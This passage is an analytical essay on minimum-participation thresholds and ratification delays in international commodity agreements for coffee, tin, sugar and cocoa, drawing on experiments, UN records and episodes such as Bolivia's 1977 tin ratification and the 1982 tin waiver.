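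Inequality between countries also does not determine how high the threshold should be. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) found that requiring every country to participate would be efficient, but that unequal countries may choose a different threshold. *Supporting Environmental Agreements under Asymmetry and Minimum Participation Rule* (Li, Fujita and Zhang, 2024) modeled payments from supporting countries and applied the threshold to the number of supporters, which would give reluctant recipients less control over entry into force. *Flexible Integration* (Harstad), prompted by the European Union's constitutional negotiations, concluded that the best scheme combines a minimum participation rule with a rule making participation mandatory. A commodity conference could use only the minimum participation rule, because it could not make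 a state ratify.

### Laboratory experiments

Gerber and colleagues tested three rules on 196 students in Hamburg, in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. Each student had 20 points a round and could contribute to a common fund, which paid every member of the group 0.4 points for each point contributed. Before contributing, students could join an institution that forced its members to contribute everything. In some groups the institution needed all four students to join, and in others it needed at least three. The remaining groups first tried for all four, and if that failed they tried again with a minimum of three.

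| Rule | Rounds with an institution | With four members | With three members | Average contribution (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 57% | 57% | 0% | 13.6 |
| At least three | 44% | 9% | 35% | 9.3 |
| All four, then at least three | 53% | 35% | 18% | 12.4 |

The plain three-member rule was easier to meet, but it made no statistically significant difference to how often institutions formed, and contributions were clearly lower under it. Students were less likely to join when the institution could form without one of them. An outsider who contributed nothing earned 44 points while the three members earned 24 each, compared with 32 each when all four joined.

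The combined rule resembles the two-step threshold of the 1981 tin agreement. The fallback helped some groups form an institution after the first attempt failed. Average contributions were not significantly lower than under the all-four rule, and there was only weak evidence that institutions with all four members were less common. Students who reached the second attempt formed institutions less often than those who had faced the three-member rule from the start. Gerber and colleagues suggest that the failed first attempt convinced these students that somebody meant to take advantage of the rest.

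McEvoy and colleagues let the players choose the threshold. Twenty times, seventy-two people in groups of six voted on it and then decided one by one whether to join, seeing the others' decisions as they were made. In half of the groups, every contribution was useful, so full membership was best. These groups chose a threshold of six in 86 of 120 votes, and all six players usually joined.

In the other groups, contributions beyond the third produced nothing, so three members were enough. These groups did much worse. They chose a threshold of three about half the time, and when they did, the three-member treaty formed only about half the time. Some players who could block the treaty did so, although joining would have earned them more money.

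McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to players' dislike of earning less than others. In the version with equal payoffs, each of three members would get 13.5 points and each of three outsiders 23.5. A member would be 10 points behind each outsider, or 6 points behind the other five players on average. If each point of that average gap bothers a player as much as losing about 0.6 of a point, the player is better off blocking the treaty and keeping 10 points. Some players voted for a threshold of three and then blocked the treaty, apparently because they had hoped to be among the outsiders.

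For commodity agreements, the experiments suggest that a country might refuse a profitable treaty because it resents outsiders benefiting without contributing, and that a lower threshold can make this more likely. They are weaker evidence about bargaining, since in neither experiment could a player ask for payment before joining, as a government with a blocking share can. McEvoy and colleagues gave some players slightly higher returns than others, 5 points per contribution against 4, and found similar results, but that difference is small compared with the one between Malaysia and Rwanda. Their experiment also had only three groups for each version of the game.

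## Late and withheld ratifications

A government that has signed a treaty but not ratified it may be waiting for its legislature to act or for other governments to offer more. The date it deposits its ratification doesn't show which. Describing the delay as bargaining also requires evidence that the government asked for something and that the treaty could not enter into force without its ratification.

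The coffee agreement of 1962, the tin agreement of 1975 and the sugar agreement of 1977 all entered into force provisionally, then definitively between six months and two years later. The delay lasted until the United States ratified the coffee and sugar agreements and Bolivia ratified the tin agreement.

### Coffee, 1962 to 1965

When the coffee agreement took effect provisionally on 1 July 1963, fourteen exporting and four importing countries had ratified it. The fourteen exporters had well under half of world exports because Brazil was not among them. Promises to seek ratification made up the difference. According to *The International Coffee Agreement, 1962* (Bilder 1963), ratifications and promises together covered twenty-five exporters with 89.5 percent of exports and twelve importers with 81.5 percent of imports.

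The importers' figure included 51.7 percent from the United States, without which it would have been 29.8 percent. The United States had notified the UN on 24 June, a week before the start, that it intended to seek ratification. It wanted the agreement running early enough to prepare for the coffee year that began on 1 October.

Promises to ratify counted only until the end of the year. Brazil ratified on 16 October and India on 19 November, bringing the number of exporters to nineteen. Madagascar became the twentieth on 26 December. The importers reached their minimum of ten countries when Australia ratified on 11 November, but those countries still accounted for far less than the required 80 percent of imports. The United States ratified on 27 December, four days before the deadline, and the agreement entered into force definitively that day. The United Nations recorded final totals of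 82.4 percent of exports and 82.3 percent of imports.

The twenty exporters did not include Congo (Brazzaville) or Dahomey, which had both acceded on 6 August. The UN listed them separately, as countries joining under a different article. If it had counted them, Costa Rica would have been the twentieth exporter in October. Leaving them out did not change the starting date, because the importers still needed the United States to meet their own condition, but it could have with a different set of late ratifiers.

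Ten more governments joined on 30 and 31 December, including the Soviet Union, Indonesia and Portugal. By the end of the year forty-six had joined, fourteen of them in the last nine days. Most of the fourteen were too small to hold up the agreement, so they had little bargaining power. They seem more likely to have been finishing paperwork before the deadline than holding out for concessions.

The American delay also had a procedural cause, at least at first. The Senate consented to ratification on 21 May 1963, but both houses of Congress still had to pass a law to give the President all the powers the agreement called for. The administration's supporters introduced a bill soon after the Senate vote, but Bilder reported later that year that Congress had not passed it and the United States had not ratified. The government had probably hoped to have the law first, and ratified without it when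 time ran out.

The law finally came in 1965. The Senate Finance Committee's *Coffee* (1965), a report on the bill dated that February, lists the powers that were missing. The President needed authority to:

- refuse coffee from member countries that arrived without a certificate of origin;
- require certificates for coffee leaving the United States, including coffee it re-exported;
- limit imports from countries outside the agreement.

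These were the main duties of an importing member. United States imports had been decisive in meeting the share condition, but for more than a year the country was a full party to the agreement while its customs service had no authority to turn away coffee shipped in breach of an exporter's quota. The condition counted a country's imports once its government had consented, whether or not that government could do what it had promised.

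The gap probably did less harm than it would have in a year of surplus. In the summer of 1963, frost and drought struck Brazil and, according to Under Secretary of State George Ball, cut its normal output by a quarter. Coffee became scarce, and by June 1964 some exporters could not fill their quotas.

### What Congress gained by waiting

The shortage also changed the politics of the bill. In August 1963 the Coffee Council set quotas of 45.7 million bags. In November, with prices rising, a proposal to raise the quotas by 2.25 percent failed by 25 votes. The United States still ratified the agreement in December. Between December and March the New York price of Santos coffee, a Brazilian grade, rose from about 37 cents a pound to almost 50, and the retail price of a one-pound can rose from 70 cents to nearly 85 over the next eight months.

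In February 1964 the Council raised the quotas by 5 percent. Further adjustments in May and June brought the total increase since August to just over 3 million bags.

Five members of the Finance Committee who opposed the bill thought the exporters had changed their minds because Congress had threatened not to pass the law. In their view, persuasion had failed in November, and the Council acted in February only after that threat. Ball instead told the committee that exporters had "acted responsibly" when prices were high because they could count on American help when prices were low. He contrasted this with 1954, when there was no such agreement and prices jumped from 58 cents to over 90 after another Brazilian frost.

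The dates fit both explanations, but they also fit a simpler one, which is that prices rose much further between the two votes and made the case for releasing more coffee harder to resist. The opponents added that exporters were pressing in early 1965 for a cut of about 2 million bags, and that the Council had held off "possibly" because the Senate was about to vote. That reason was a guess, but members of Congress clearly saw the unpassed law as a way to influence quotas, which makes the second half of the American delay look more like bargaining than the first.

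The bargaining was unusual because the treaty was already in force and the United States had ratified it, so the exporters and the State Department no longer needed to bargain with Congress for ratification. Congress could still withhold enforcement, and it kept some of that power even in the bill. The committee limited the President's new powers to the period up to 30 September 1968 and provided for them to end sooner if Congress found that coffee prices had risen without justification.

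### Bolivia's ratification of the tin agreement

The 1975 tin agreement began provisionally on 1 July 1976. It would lapse unless producers with 950 votes and nine consuming countries with 300 votes fully ratified it within a year.

The consuming countries were soon ready. Denmark became the ninth of them to ratify on 12 August 1976, according to the dates in UK Parliament's *International Tin Agreement, 1975*, and the nine together had 421 votes. The producers took much longer. The table combines those dates with the votes in the annex to the United Nations text.

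| Producer | Ratified | Votes | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 18 March 1976 | 426 | 426 |
| Thailand | 24 May 1976 | 126 | 552 |
| Nigeria | 6 July 1976 | 45 | 597 |
| Indonesia | 3 August 1976 | 138 | 735 |
| Australia | 8 November 1976 | 47 | 782 |
| Bolivia | 14 June 1977 | 179 | 961 |
| Zaire | 25 July 1977 | 39 | 1,000 |

From 8 November, the agreement lacked only Bolivia's ratification, and no other country's could have replaced it. Even if Zaire had also ratified, the total without Bolivia would have been only 821. Bolivia ratified on 14 June 1977, when the agreement had a little over two weeks left. The United Nations' *Fifth International Tin Agreement, 1975*, the depositary's summary of the treaty's status, gives that day as the date of definitive entry into force.

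Zaire was later still. Its absence alone could not stop the agreement, but while it stayed out, the agreement needed all six of the other producers, even Nigeria and Australia. A small producer's delay can give a veto to countries that would not otherwise have one.

There is good evidence that Bolivia was holding out for a higher floor price, with regular revisions to keep it in line with the cost of production. Witzig explains that Bolivia had the highest costs of any producer on the Tin Council. Its ore lay in hard rock at high altitude and was getting poorer, and its mines used antiquated machinery. Tin also brought in almost half of its export earnings, and the miners' unions were politically powerful.

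Like player P in the earlier example, Bolivia had little to lose if the treaty failed. On 25 January 1977 tin sold in Penang for 1,483 Malaysian dollars a picul (about 60 kilograms). The Business Times (1977) reported that this was 158 dollars above the agreement's ceiling and that smelters were meeting only 15 to 20 percent of demand. The market price was almost 40 percent above the agreement's floor of 1,075 dollars, so the floor was not supporting the price of Bolivia's sales that year. Losing it would not have reduced Bolivia's income until prices fell a long way.

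### What Bolivia won

The price range went up twice around the time Bolivia ratified. In December 1976 producers asked to raise the floor by 10 percent and the ceiling by 14 percent, while the United States was willing to accept 5 and 8 percent. The Council settled on 7.5 and 12 percent, with only the United States voting against.

Early in 1977 the Council set up an Economic and Price Review Panel of four producers and four consumers to study the industry twice a year and report on whether the price range was still appropriate. Witzig attributes its creation to the quarrels over the price range and "Bolivia's threat not to ratify". After its first meeting the panel recommended an increase, and the Council raised the floor by 12 percent to 1,200 dollars and the ceiling by 13 percent to 1,500 dollars. Together with the earlier increase, this raised the floor by about 20 percent.

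The panel is the clearest example of what Bolivia gained by waiting, because Witzig connects it directly to the threat. It also came at a natural moment for concessions. The agreement required the Council to meet and consider the situation if the treaty was still only provisionally in force at the turn of the year, six months after its predecessor had ended.

The price increases are harder to credit to Bolivia. Every producer wanted them, and the old range had stopped working. Plodpradista notes in a master's thesis, *The International Tin Council and Its Alternatives*, that the buffer stock ran out of tin in January 1977, so the manager could no longer defend the ceiling. A higher range would have had strong support even if Bolivia had ratified with the rest. Witzig also dates the second increase only to between early 1977 and January 1978, so the Council may have agreed to it after Bolivia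 had ratified.

Bolivia did not get its main demand, a floor that followed the cost of production. The panel could only advise, and the United States went on arguing that costs should not be the sole basis for the range, especially since producers wanted to count their own taxes as costs. In July 1978 Bolivia opposed an informal deal that raised the floor to 1,350 dollars, but the increase went ahead. A year later it voted against another increase because it thought the amount too small, but that increase also went ahead.

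Bolivia had more leverage before it ratified than after. It held 179 of the producers' 1,000 votes and could have ended the agreement by withholding ratification until July 1977. Once it had ratified, those votes were too few to defeat even a proposal that needed two-thirds of the producers.

Witzig's account of the motive calls for some caution because he wrote it about four years later, for the government that had opposed every increase in the range. But he describes a specific Bolivian demand, a threat and a partial concession, and Bolivia's conduct after 1977 is consistent with the demand. There is no comparable evidence for the other late ratifications of this agreement.

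Several consumers ratified later than Bolivia. Governments had 90 days to ratify as they had promised, and Ireland did so on the last day. Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Belgium, the European Economic Community and Turkey all missed the deadline, and the Community and Turkey did not complete the process until December 1978. The consumers had met their threshold two years earlier, so none of them could have won concessions by waiting.

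### Sugar and American farm prices

The 1977 sugar agreement entered into force provisionally on 1 January 1978. The United States had signed it on 9 December 1977, and President Carter asked the Senate for its consent on 25 January 1978 (Carter 1978, *International Sugar Agreement, 1977 Message to the Senate Transmitting the Agreement*). The Senate consented twenty-two months later, on 30 November 1979. The United States ratified on 2 January 1980, and the agreement entered into force definitively the same day. In April, Congress passed the law needed to carry it out.

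The most likely reason for the delay before the Senate vote is that the treaty had become tied to the price the US government guaranteed its own sugar growers. Opposition to the treaty itself cannot explain the delay, because Voteview's *96th Congress > Senate > Vote 446* records the result as 80 to 11, when 61 votes would have been enough.

The United States imported more sugar than any other country, but American farmers also grew large amounts of it, whereas the country produced little coffee or tin. The agreement aimed to keep the world price between 11 and 21 cents a pound, using export quotas to keep it above the minimum and reserve stocks of about 2.5 million tons to keep it below the maximum. A separate farm law, also passed in 1977, set a domestic support price of 13.5 cents. Carter explained that the 11-cent minimum and the support price were roughly equivalent, because sugar bought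 abroad at 11 cents would cost about 13.5 cents in the United States after normal duty and transport.

If the world price is 8 cents, imported sugar costs about 10.5 cents on arrival, 3 cents below the support price. The government then has to make up the difference, for example with an extra fee on imports. If export quotas keep the world price at 11 cents, no extra fee is needed. Carter expected the agreement, once fully working, to remove the need for the additional tariffs and fees his administration had recently imposed.

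This arithmetic worked only while the support price stayed near 13.5 cents. If Congress had raised it to 16 cents, a world price of 11 cents would have left a gap of 2.5 cents, and the fees would have had to stay. Senators who wanted more for growers therefore had a reason to settle the domestic price before voting on the treaty. They also had little reason to hurry, because import fees were protecting growers in the meantime.

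If that was the reason, American senators were bargaining with their own President and with each other over a domestic law, whereas Bolivia wanted other governments to change how they ran the agreement. Sugar exporters could not have settled the senators' dispute by making concessions. Foreign governments may find this sort of delay the most frustrating for that reason.

### Why the United States ratified the tin agreement faster

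The United States ratified the 1975 tin agreement less than eight months after signing it, compared with fifteen months for coffee and almost twenty-five for sugar. It signed on 11 March 1976, the Senate consented by 71 votes to 17 on 16 September, and the government ratified on 28 October.

One reason was that the treaty did not require the United States to contribute to the tin buffer stock. Producers had wanted consumers' contributions to be compulsory. The American delegates objected, partly because a treaty without that requirement needed only the Senate's consent, while a contribution needed the approval of the whole Congress. The other governments badly wanted the United States, the largest consumer of tin, to join, so they left contributions voluntary, and it could ratify without a vote of the whole Congress.

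The second vote came later. The President did not sign a law allowing a contribution of up to 5,000 long tons of tin from the American strategic stockpile until December 1979. A dispute followed over how to value the metal, and in late 1980, when the agreement was more than four years old, officials were still arranging delivery of the first 1,500 tonnes.

The tin negotiators got the United States to ratify quickly by leaving out the obligation that would have delayed it. As a result, the buffer stock received no American tin during the years when it had none of its own to sell. The coffee agreement kept its obligation, and the United States joined before it could meet that obligation. In both cases, the date on which the largest importer ratified was a poor guide to when it began helping to carry out the agreement.

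### How long the agreements took

The table counts months, to the nearest whole month, from the date of each treaty's adoption.

| Agreement | Adopted | Months to provisional start | Months to definitive start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tin 1954 | 1 March 1954 | No provisional start allowed | 28 |
| Coffee 1962 | 28 September 1962 | 9 | 15 |
| Tin 1975 | 21 June 1975 | 12 | 24 |
| Sugar 1977 | 7 October 1977 | 3 | 27 |
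| Tin 1981 | 26 June 1981 | 12 | Never |

Provisional entry into force saved a good deal of time. The first tin agreement could not use it and took more than two years to have any effect. The next three treaties in the table were all operating within about a year, and governments ran them provisionally for six months, eleven months and two years before the ratifications were complete. But a government can benefit from a working agreement while it puts off ratifying, so the pressure to ratify has to come from a deadline. For coffee and for tin in 1977, the decisive ratification came in the last days or weeks before a deadline.

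The provisional figures are a poor measure of how quickly governments moved. Both later tin agreements took twelve months because they had to wait for their predecessors to expire.

Five treaties are also too few to support an average, and they are not a random sample of the coffee, cocoa, tin and sugar agreements. They include all the cases with the most eventful ratifications but no cocoa agreement. One country's delay can account for much of the time a treaty takes. If Bolivia had ratified on the same day as Australia, the 1975 tin agreement would have taken 17 months instead of 24.

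## Starting an agreement with the shares unmet

The 1975 tin agreement would have lapsed if Bolivia had not ratified it. Under other commodity agreements, governments that had already accepted the treaty could meet and decide to bring it into force among themselves, even if the required shares had not been met. They did this for cocoa in 1981, tin in 1982 and cocoa again in 2012.

### Tin in June 1982

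Article 55 of the sixth tin agreement required the UN Secretary-General to call a meeting if the percentages were still unmet on 1 June 1982. By then producers had met the lower threshold. Malaysia and Indonesia had ratified, and Thailand and Australia had promised to apply the agreement provisionally. Together the four accounted for 79.00 percent of production. Consumers had reached only about 30 percent of consumption, well short of the 65 percent required.

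Governments met in Geneva on 10, 11 and 23 June. On the last day they adopted the United Nations' *Decision* (1982), which brought the agreement into force provisionally on 1 July, the day after the fifth agreement expired. The table combines the annex shares with the deposit dates the United Nations published with the treaty.

| Percent of annex total | Fully accepted | Promised provisional application | Total |
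|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Malaysia, Indonesia: 53.77 | Thailand, Australia: 25.23 | 79.00 |
| Consumers on 23 June | Norway, Sweden: 0.50 | European Economic Community and its members, Canada, Finland: 29.95 | 30.45 |
| Consumers on 1 July | Norway, Sweden, Japan: 17.70 | The same, and India: 31.32 | 49.02 |

The UN lists Japan and India among the states that took the decision, but they deposited their documents five days later, on 28 June. Article 55 let governments that had not yet ratified or promised provisional application attend only as observers. Japan had signed in February, and the other governments probably knew that its acceptance was on the way. Without it, they would have started the agreement with members that accounted for less than a third of consumption.

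Most of the consumers' share came from governments that had made promises but had not ratified. The 1962 coffee agreement had let only governments that had ratified start it with the shares unmet. Under that rule, Malaysia, Indonesia, Norway and Sweden would have made the decision in Geneva. Norway and Sweden, with half of one percent of consumption, would have held all the consumers' votes.

The producers' 79 percent also overstated their share of world mine production. The British Department of Industry's *Briefing for the House of Commons Select Committee on Industry and Trade* (November 1982) put Malaysia's share at about 26 percent and those of Indonesia and Thailand at about 14 percent each. Together the three countries had about 54 percent, compared with 73 percent in the annex. If the 79 percent is scaled down in the same proportion, the four producers that started the agreement had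 a little under 60 percent.

### The case for and against starting

The United States and the Soviet Union, both members of the fifth agreement, had decided not to join the sixth. According to the Department of Industry, both consumers and producers doubted that such a limited agreement could work. The Southeast Asian producers, led by Malaysia, considered forming their own cartel instead.

Malaysia had been preparing for this for months. In February its government announced it would cut tin production by as much as 25 percent over several years. Industry sources quoted in The Press' *Malaysia to cut back tin output* (1982) thought the cuts would break the sixth agreement, which allowed cutbacks only with the Tin Council's consent. They also said Malaysia did not expect the agreement to start, because so few countries had signed. The minister responsible, Paul Leong, thought a producers'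 pact could exist alongside the agreement.

In March Malaysia's deputy prime minister proposed forming an association modeled on OPEC, the oil exporters' group, if governments did not sign the new agreement. *Tin mission* (1982), in The Press, reported this and also that Indonesia's mining minister, Subroto, was leaving for Europe to persuade governments to sign. Both producers wanted the same consumer countries to join, but Malaysia was more willing to proceed without them.

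Producers also had a grievance against the largest absentee, the United States. Its government held about 190,000 tons of tin in its strategic stockpile, but the law required it to keep only 42,500. It began selling large amounts for export in December 1981, and by early March the New York price had fallen from nearly $7.70 a pound to less than $6.30, according to Multinational Monitor's *Tin Producers and Buyers Battle on the International Market*. By the magazine's figures, the surplus still available was about as large as a year's consumption. The sixth agreement required members to sell from such stocks without unduly disrupting production and employment in the producing countries, but the United States, the seller that worried producers most, would not be a member and so would not be bound by this rule.

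The consumers had suspicions too. An unidentified buyer had driven the tin price up by 22 percent in the four months from July 1981, and the press linked the purchases to producers. British officials thought a main aim of the buying was to justify raising the prices at which the buffer stock manager had to act. The Community and nine of its ten members signed the agreement with a written understanding that nobody would use it to support manipulation of the tin market.

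The main argument for starting the new agreement was that limits on tin exports would otherwise end during a glut, with a large stock of tin overhanging the market. The buying scheme had collapsed in February 1982, and the manager had to buy large quantities of tin to defend the floor price. In April the Tin Council cut exports by 15 percent, but only until the fifth agreement ended on 30 June. By late June tin was selling at $10,920 a metric ton, close to its lowest price in five years.

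The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Asian tin nations forming producers' pact* (1982) reported that Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia announced their pact just before the final session in Geneva. But Indonesia pressed Malaysia to accept the sixth agreement as well, and the meeting went ahead. The new agreement immediately restricted exports by 36 percent for the third quarter.

In April 1983 seven countries agreed to form the Association of Tin Producing Countries. The Press' *Tin cartel formed* (1983) noted that it would not replace the agreement with consumers, so Malaysia did not have to choose between the two. Three of the seven, Bolivia, Nigeria and Zaire, had not been among the producers that started the sixth agreement.

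### Cocoa in 1981

The old cocoa agreement expired before governments adopted a new one. The United Nations' *International Cocoa Agreement, 1975* records that the 1975 treaty expired on 31 March 1980. Governments adopted the next one on 19 November 1980, and it took effect on 1 August 1981, after sixteen months without any agreement.

To enter into force, the United Nations' *International Cocoa Agreement, 1980* (1981) required the participation of at least five exporting countries with 80 percent of exports, and of importing countries with 70 percent of imports. Promises to apply the agreement provisionally counted toward a provisional start. If these conditions were not met by 31 May 1981, the Secretary-General had to call a meeting of governments as soon as practicable. The governments decided on 30 June to start the agreement a month later, according to the United Nations' *Accord international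 de 1980 sur le cacao*.

The most important absentee was Ivory Coast, whose 22.52 percent of exports was enough to block the agreement by itself. The Dominican Republic, with 2.35 percent, was also absent, so the participating exporters had at most 75.13 percent. Brazil had ratified the agreement, while Ghana, the largest exporter in the annex, had only promised to apply it provisionally. Importers had at least 58.58 percent and were also short of their threshold. The United States, the largest importer with 22.54 percent, stayed out.

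Several governments acted after the deadline but before the meeting made its decision. West Germany, the second-largest importer with 12.97 percent, gave its notification on 26 June, and the Community followed on 29 June. Latecomers had a reason to act before the meeting decided, because only governments that had accepted the treaty or promised to apply it could take part in the decision.

The article also let governments that had started the agreement provisionally meet again to make it definitive, keep it provisional or end it.

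### Cocoa in 2012

By 2012 cocoa governments no longer tried to control prices, so a missing exporter could do much less harm. They were also much further from their exporters' threshold. On 18 September 2012, six exporting countries with 43.17 percent of exports had accepted the 2010 agreement or promised to apply it, well short of the required 80 percent. Importers had reached 54.90 percent and needed 60 percent. These totals are from the *Report of the meeting convened pursuant to article 57, paragraph 3* (2012) by UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body that had called the meeting.

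Delegates met in London the next day and decided unanimously to start the agreement on 1 October. The exporters that agreed were Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Dominican Republic and Togo, and the importers were the European Union and Switzerland. Gabon and Guinea had also accepted the treaty or promised to apply it, but sent no delegates, so they could not be listed as adopting the decision.

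Many of the exporters that had not yet joined the agreement attended the meeting. Brazil, Indonesia and Cameroon had signed but had not completed their domestic procedures, and their delegates promised to do their best to finish soon. Nigeria's delegate said the country wanted to remain a member. Ghana, which had signed in 2011, sent six delegates.

| | Cocoa, 1981 | Tin, 1982 | Cocoa, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
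| Decision | 30 June 1981 | 23 June 1982 | 19 September 2012 |
| Start | 1 August 1981 | 1 July 1982 | 1 October 2012 |
| Exporters or producers | At most 75.13% (80% needed) | 79.00% (65% needed) | 43.17% (80% needed) |
| Importers or consumers | At least 58.58% (70% needed) | 30.45%, then 49.02% (65% needed) | 54.90% (60% needed) |
| Notable absentees | Ivory Coast, United States | United States, Soviet Union, Bolivia | Ghana, Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil |

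The percentages needed are those for a provisional start.

### What provisional application binds a state to

All three agreements depended on governments' promises to apply them provisionally. Such a promise is a greater commitment than the first coffee members made. They had announced only that they would seek ratification, and Bilder found their status ambiguous.

The fullest statement of the law is the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties*, completed in 2021 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The UN General Assembly took note of it that December. Under Guideline 6, provisional application produces "a legally binding obligation to apply the treaty", unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise. A state that breaks this obligation is responsible for the breach, as if it had ratified the treaty.

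The guide came long after the tin and early cocoa agreements, but their texts are consistent with it. The 1980 cocoa agreement defined a contracting party as a government that had consented to be bound "provisionally or definitively". The sixth tin agreement counted provisional members as members.

The wording of these treaties can still mislead. According to the UN Secretariat's memorandum *Provisional application of treaties* (2013), the drafters of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties first used the term "provisional entry into force". Governments changed this to provisional "application" at the conference that adopted the Convention. Commodity agreements kept using both terms, with "provisional entry into force" for the start of the treaty and "provisional application" for what each state had promised.

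The exception in guideline 6 matters a great deal for tin. A government promised to apply the sixth agreement only "within the limitations" of its constitutional and legislative procedures. The promise was binding, but national law determined how much it covered. A government whose laws kept it from paying into the buffer stock still owed its share of the administrative costs. It also lost its vote on some matters, including prices and export control.

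At least six consumers were in this position when the agreement began: Belgium, Canada, Finland, West Germany, Greece and Luxembourg. Together they had 12.32 percent of consumption, a quarter of the participating consumers' total. The UN's list marks Japan the same way, which is odd because Japan had fully accepted the agreement and the exemption was only for provisional members. Greece also declared that it reserved its position on interest on late payments for the period before it ratified, although the agreement did not allow reservations.

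A provisional member can usually leave more easily than one that has ratified. Under article 25 of the Vienna Convention, a state can end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, unless the treaty provides or the negotiating states have agreed otherwise. But states that had ratified could sometimes leave almost as easily. Any member of the 1980 cocoa agreement could withdraw on 90 days' notice. A member of the tin agreement that left early lost its share of the buffer stock, unless it had waited a year and then given twelve months' notice.

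For a treaty that relies on members' money, the most serious weakness of provisional application is that national law can limit what a state does under it. A state that has promised to apply the treaty may be legally bound and still contribute nothing to its main tool.

### Does a threshold still work if governments can waive it?

A share condition puts pressure on a reluctant country because the treaty fails if that country refuses to join. If the other governments can meet and go ahead anyway, the country can stay out and still benefit from their restraint.

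The six-player example shows how far a waiver can weaken the condition. With a threshold of six, a player gets 27 points by joining and 10 by refusing, because the treaty collapses if anyone refuses. If the other five can waive the threshold, they will, because they would each get 22.5 points by going ahead and only 10 by giving up. The player who refused then gets 32.5, more than by joining. Four players would also go ahead, for 18 points each, and so would three, for 13.5, but two would not, because they would get only 9. If everyone foresees this, a threshold of six that the players can waive is no stronger than a threshold of three.

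The effect is smaller if a waiver is uncertain. A player who refuses gets 32.5 if the others go ahead and 10 if they don't, compared with 27 for joining. Refusing therefore yields more on average only if the chance of a waiver is above about 76 percent. A decision meeting need not remove the threshold's incentive to join the first time, when nobody knows whether the others will use the meeting to waive the threshold. It weakens that incentive more once governments expect a waiver.

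A waiver also weakens a country that is holding out for concessions. As the earlier example of player P showed, the others will offer far less for a reluctant country's consent if they can go ahead without it. The country will also ask for more, because staying outside is then worth more to it. It may therefore stay out, but governments that expect a member to exploit its veto may accept that risk.

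Bolivia's behavior fits this reasoning. It ratified the fifth tin agreement, which had no decision meeting, two weeks before the agreement would have lapsed. The sixth agreement did have a decision meeting, and Bolivia had still not joined when it began. But this is weak evidence, because in 1982 Bolivia could no longer block a tin agreement alone, and consumers were so far below their threshold that its ratification would not have started the agreement automatically.

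One argument for the waiver is that there would have been no agreement without it, which is largely true for tin. Once the United States and the Soviet Union had decided to stay out, the remaining consumers could not reach 65 percent even if all of them joined. A strict threshold would have helped only if it had persuaded one of the two to join, and it can only persuade a country that prefers the treaty to no treaty. The United States had opposed every increase in the price range under the fifth agreement and had a large stockpile to sell, so the prospect of no tin agreement is unlikely to have persuaded it.

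The cocoa case of 1981 is a better test because governments had already gone over a year without an agreement, the outcome that a strict threshold would threaten. Ivory Coast still did not join. It may have expected the others to go ahead without it, but the lapse clearly had not persuaded it. It did join the next agreement, which began in January 1987, as vLex's *International Cocoa Agreement, 1986* shows. Its agriculture minister had welcomed that agreement as a compromise whose larger resources would make it better at steadying prices. Better terms probably did more to persuade Ivory Coast to join than any threshold could have.

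Governments also had options between the full agreement and none. The tin producers could have relied on their own association, or governments could have negotiated a smaller treaty designed for a market without the United States. Instead, the governments in Geneva waived the threshold and kept a text whose price range, buffer stock and voting rules they had drafted for a larger membership. The unmet threshold was a useful warning that those terms might not suit a smaller group. Three years later the tin system collapsed, though for several reasons besides its missing members.

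Waiving the threshold did less harm to the protection it gives early joiners. A government that ratifies first wants to know that it will not have to restrict its exports alone. The governments that have already committed meet to decide whether the membership is large enough, and their decision binds only those that agree to it. Malaysia ratified the sixth tin agreement in September 1981, nearly ten months before it began, and could still have rejected it in June 1982.

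The strongest evidence for the objection is that none of the three agreements started by a decision meeting has a recorded definitive entry into force. By contrast, the coffee agreement of 1962 and the tin and cocoa agreements of 1975 began provisionally with their shares met, counting promises, and all three later became definitive. Part of the difference comes from selection, since governments needed a waiver only where large countries were missing. But a meeting also removes the deadline, and the earlier ratifications of the coffee and tin agreements show how much a deadline can matter.

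The Netherlands, for example, applied the 1980 cocoa agreement provisionally from the first day but became fully bound only on 5 October 1984, according to the entry *International Cocoa Agreement, 1980* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The agreement's original three-year term had ended five days earlier, and the treaty was still running only because the Cocoa Council had extended it.

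The countries missing in 2012 were mostly slow to join, and the waiver did not keep them out. Indonesia ratified six weeks after the agreement began and Ghana about a month later, and Cameroon promised provisional application in January 2013. The other two, Brazil and Nigeria, took much longer. The United Nations' *Accord international sur le cacao, 2010* dates Brazil's ratification to 9 November 2017 and Nigeria's accession to 10 October 2018, five and six years after their delegates had spoken in London. Under a strict threshold, the other members might have waited years for these two, even though the treaty no longer controlled prices and could work reasonably well without them.

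## Agreements weakened by countries that stayed outside

In the late 1970s and the 1980s, when governments still tried to control prices, at least one large exporter stayed outside each of the sugar, cocoa and tin agreements. None of the three agreements held its price. The absence of large exporters probably explains the failure of the sugar agreement. For cocoa and tin, the members' own decisions about prices and money seem to have done at least as much damage as their absence did.

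### Sugar and the European Community

When the 1977 sugar agreement entered definitively into force in January 1980, the European Economic Community had still not joined. It was the world's second-largest sugar exporter, after Cuba, according to a 1983 European Commission paper on the case for a new agreement.

A British minister told Parliament that the Community had proposed its terms for joining only towards the end of the 1977 conference, too late for a full discussion (Hansard, 1977). Governments therefore added a clause that would let it join later on special terms, still to be negotiated, but it never did. By 1983 the Commission was giving a different reason for staying out: the Community regarded the agreement as ineffective. This reasoning was partly circular, because the Community's own sugar was one cause of the ineffectiveness.

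Sugar often cost more inside the Community than outside, and exporters then received a refund to keep them competitive. Suppose the price is 20 cents a pound inside the Community and 11 cents on the world market. With a refund of 9 cents, the exporter receives 20. If the world price falls to 7 cents, the refund rises to 13 and the exporter still receives 20. According to another ministerial answer in Hansard, the Community could charge a levy on exports instead when world prices were well above its own.

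This made the Community harder for the agreement to cope with than Country N in the coffee example. N sold more because the members had pushed up the price. Community exporters had little reason to sell less even when the price collapsed, and a levy could hold back their exports when sugar was short elsewhere. Both effects pushed the price away from the middle of the agreement's range.

The agreement also tried to steady a fairly small market. In 1978–80 the world produced about 87.6 million tons of sugar a year, but countries sold only 18.4 million on the free market. An extra million tons of exports equaled about 1 percent of production but more than 5 percent of that market.

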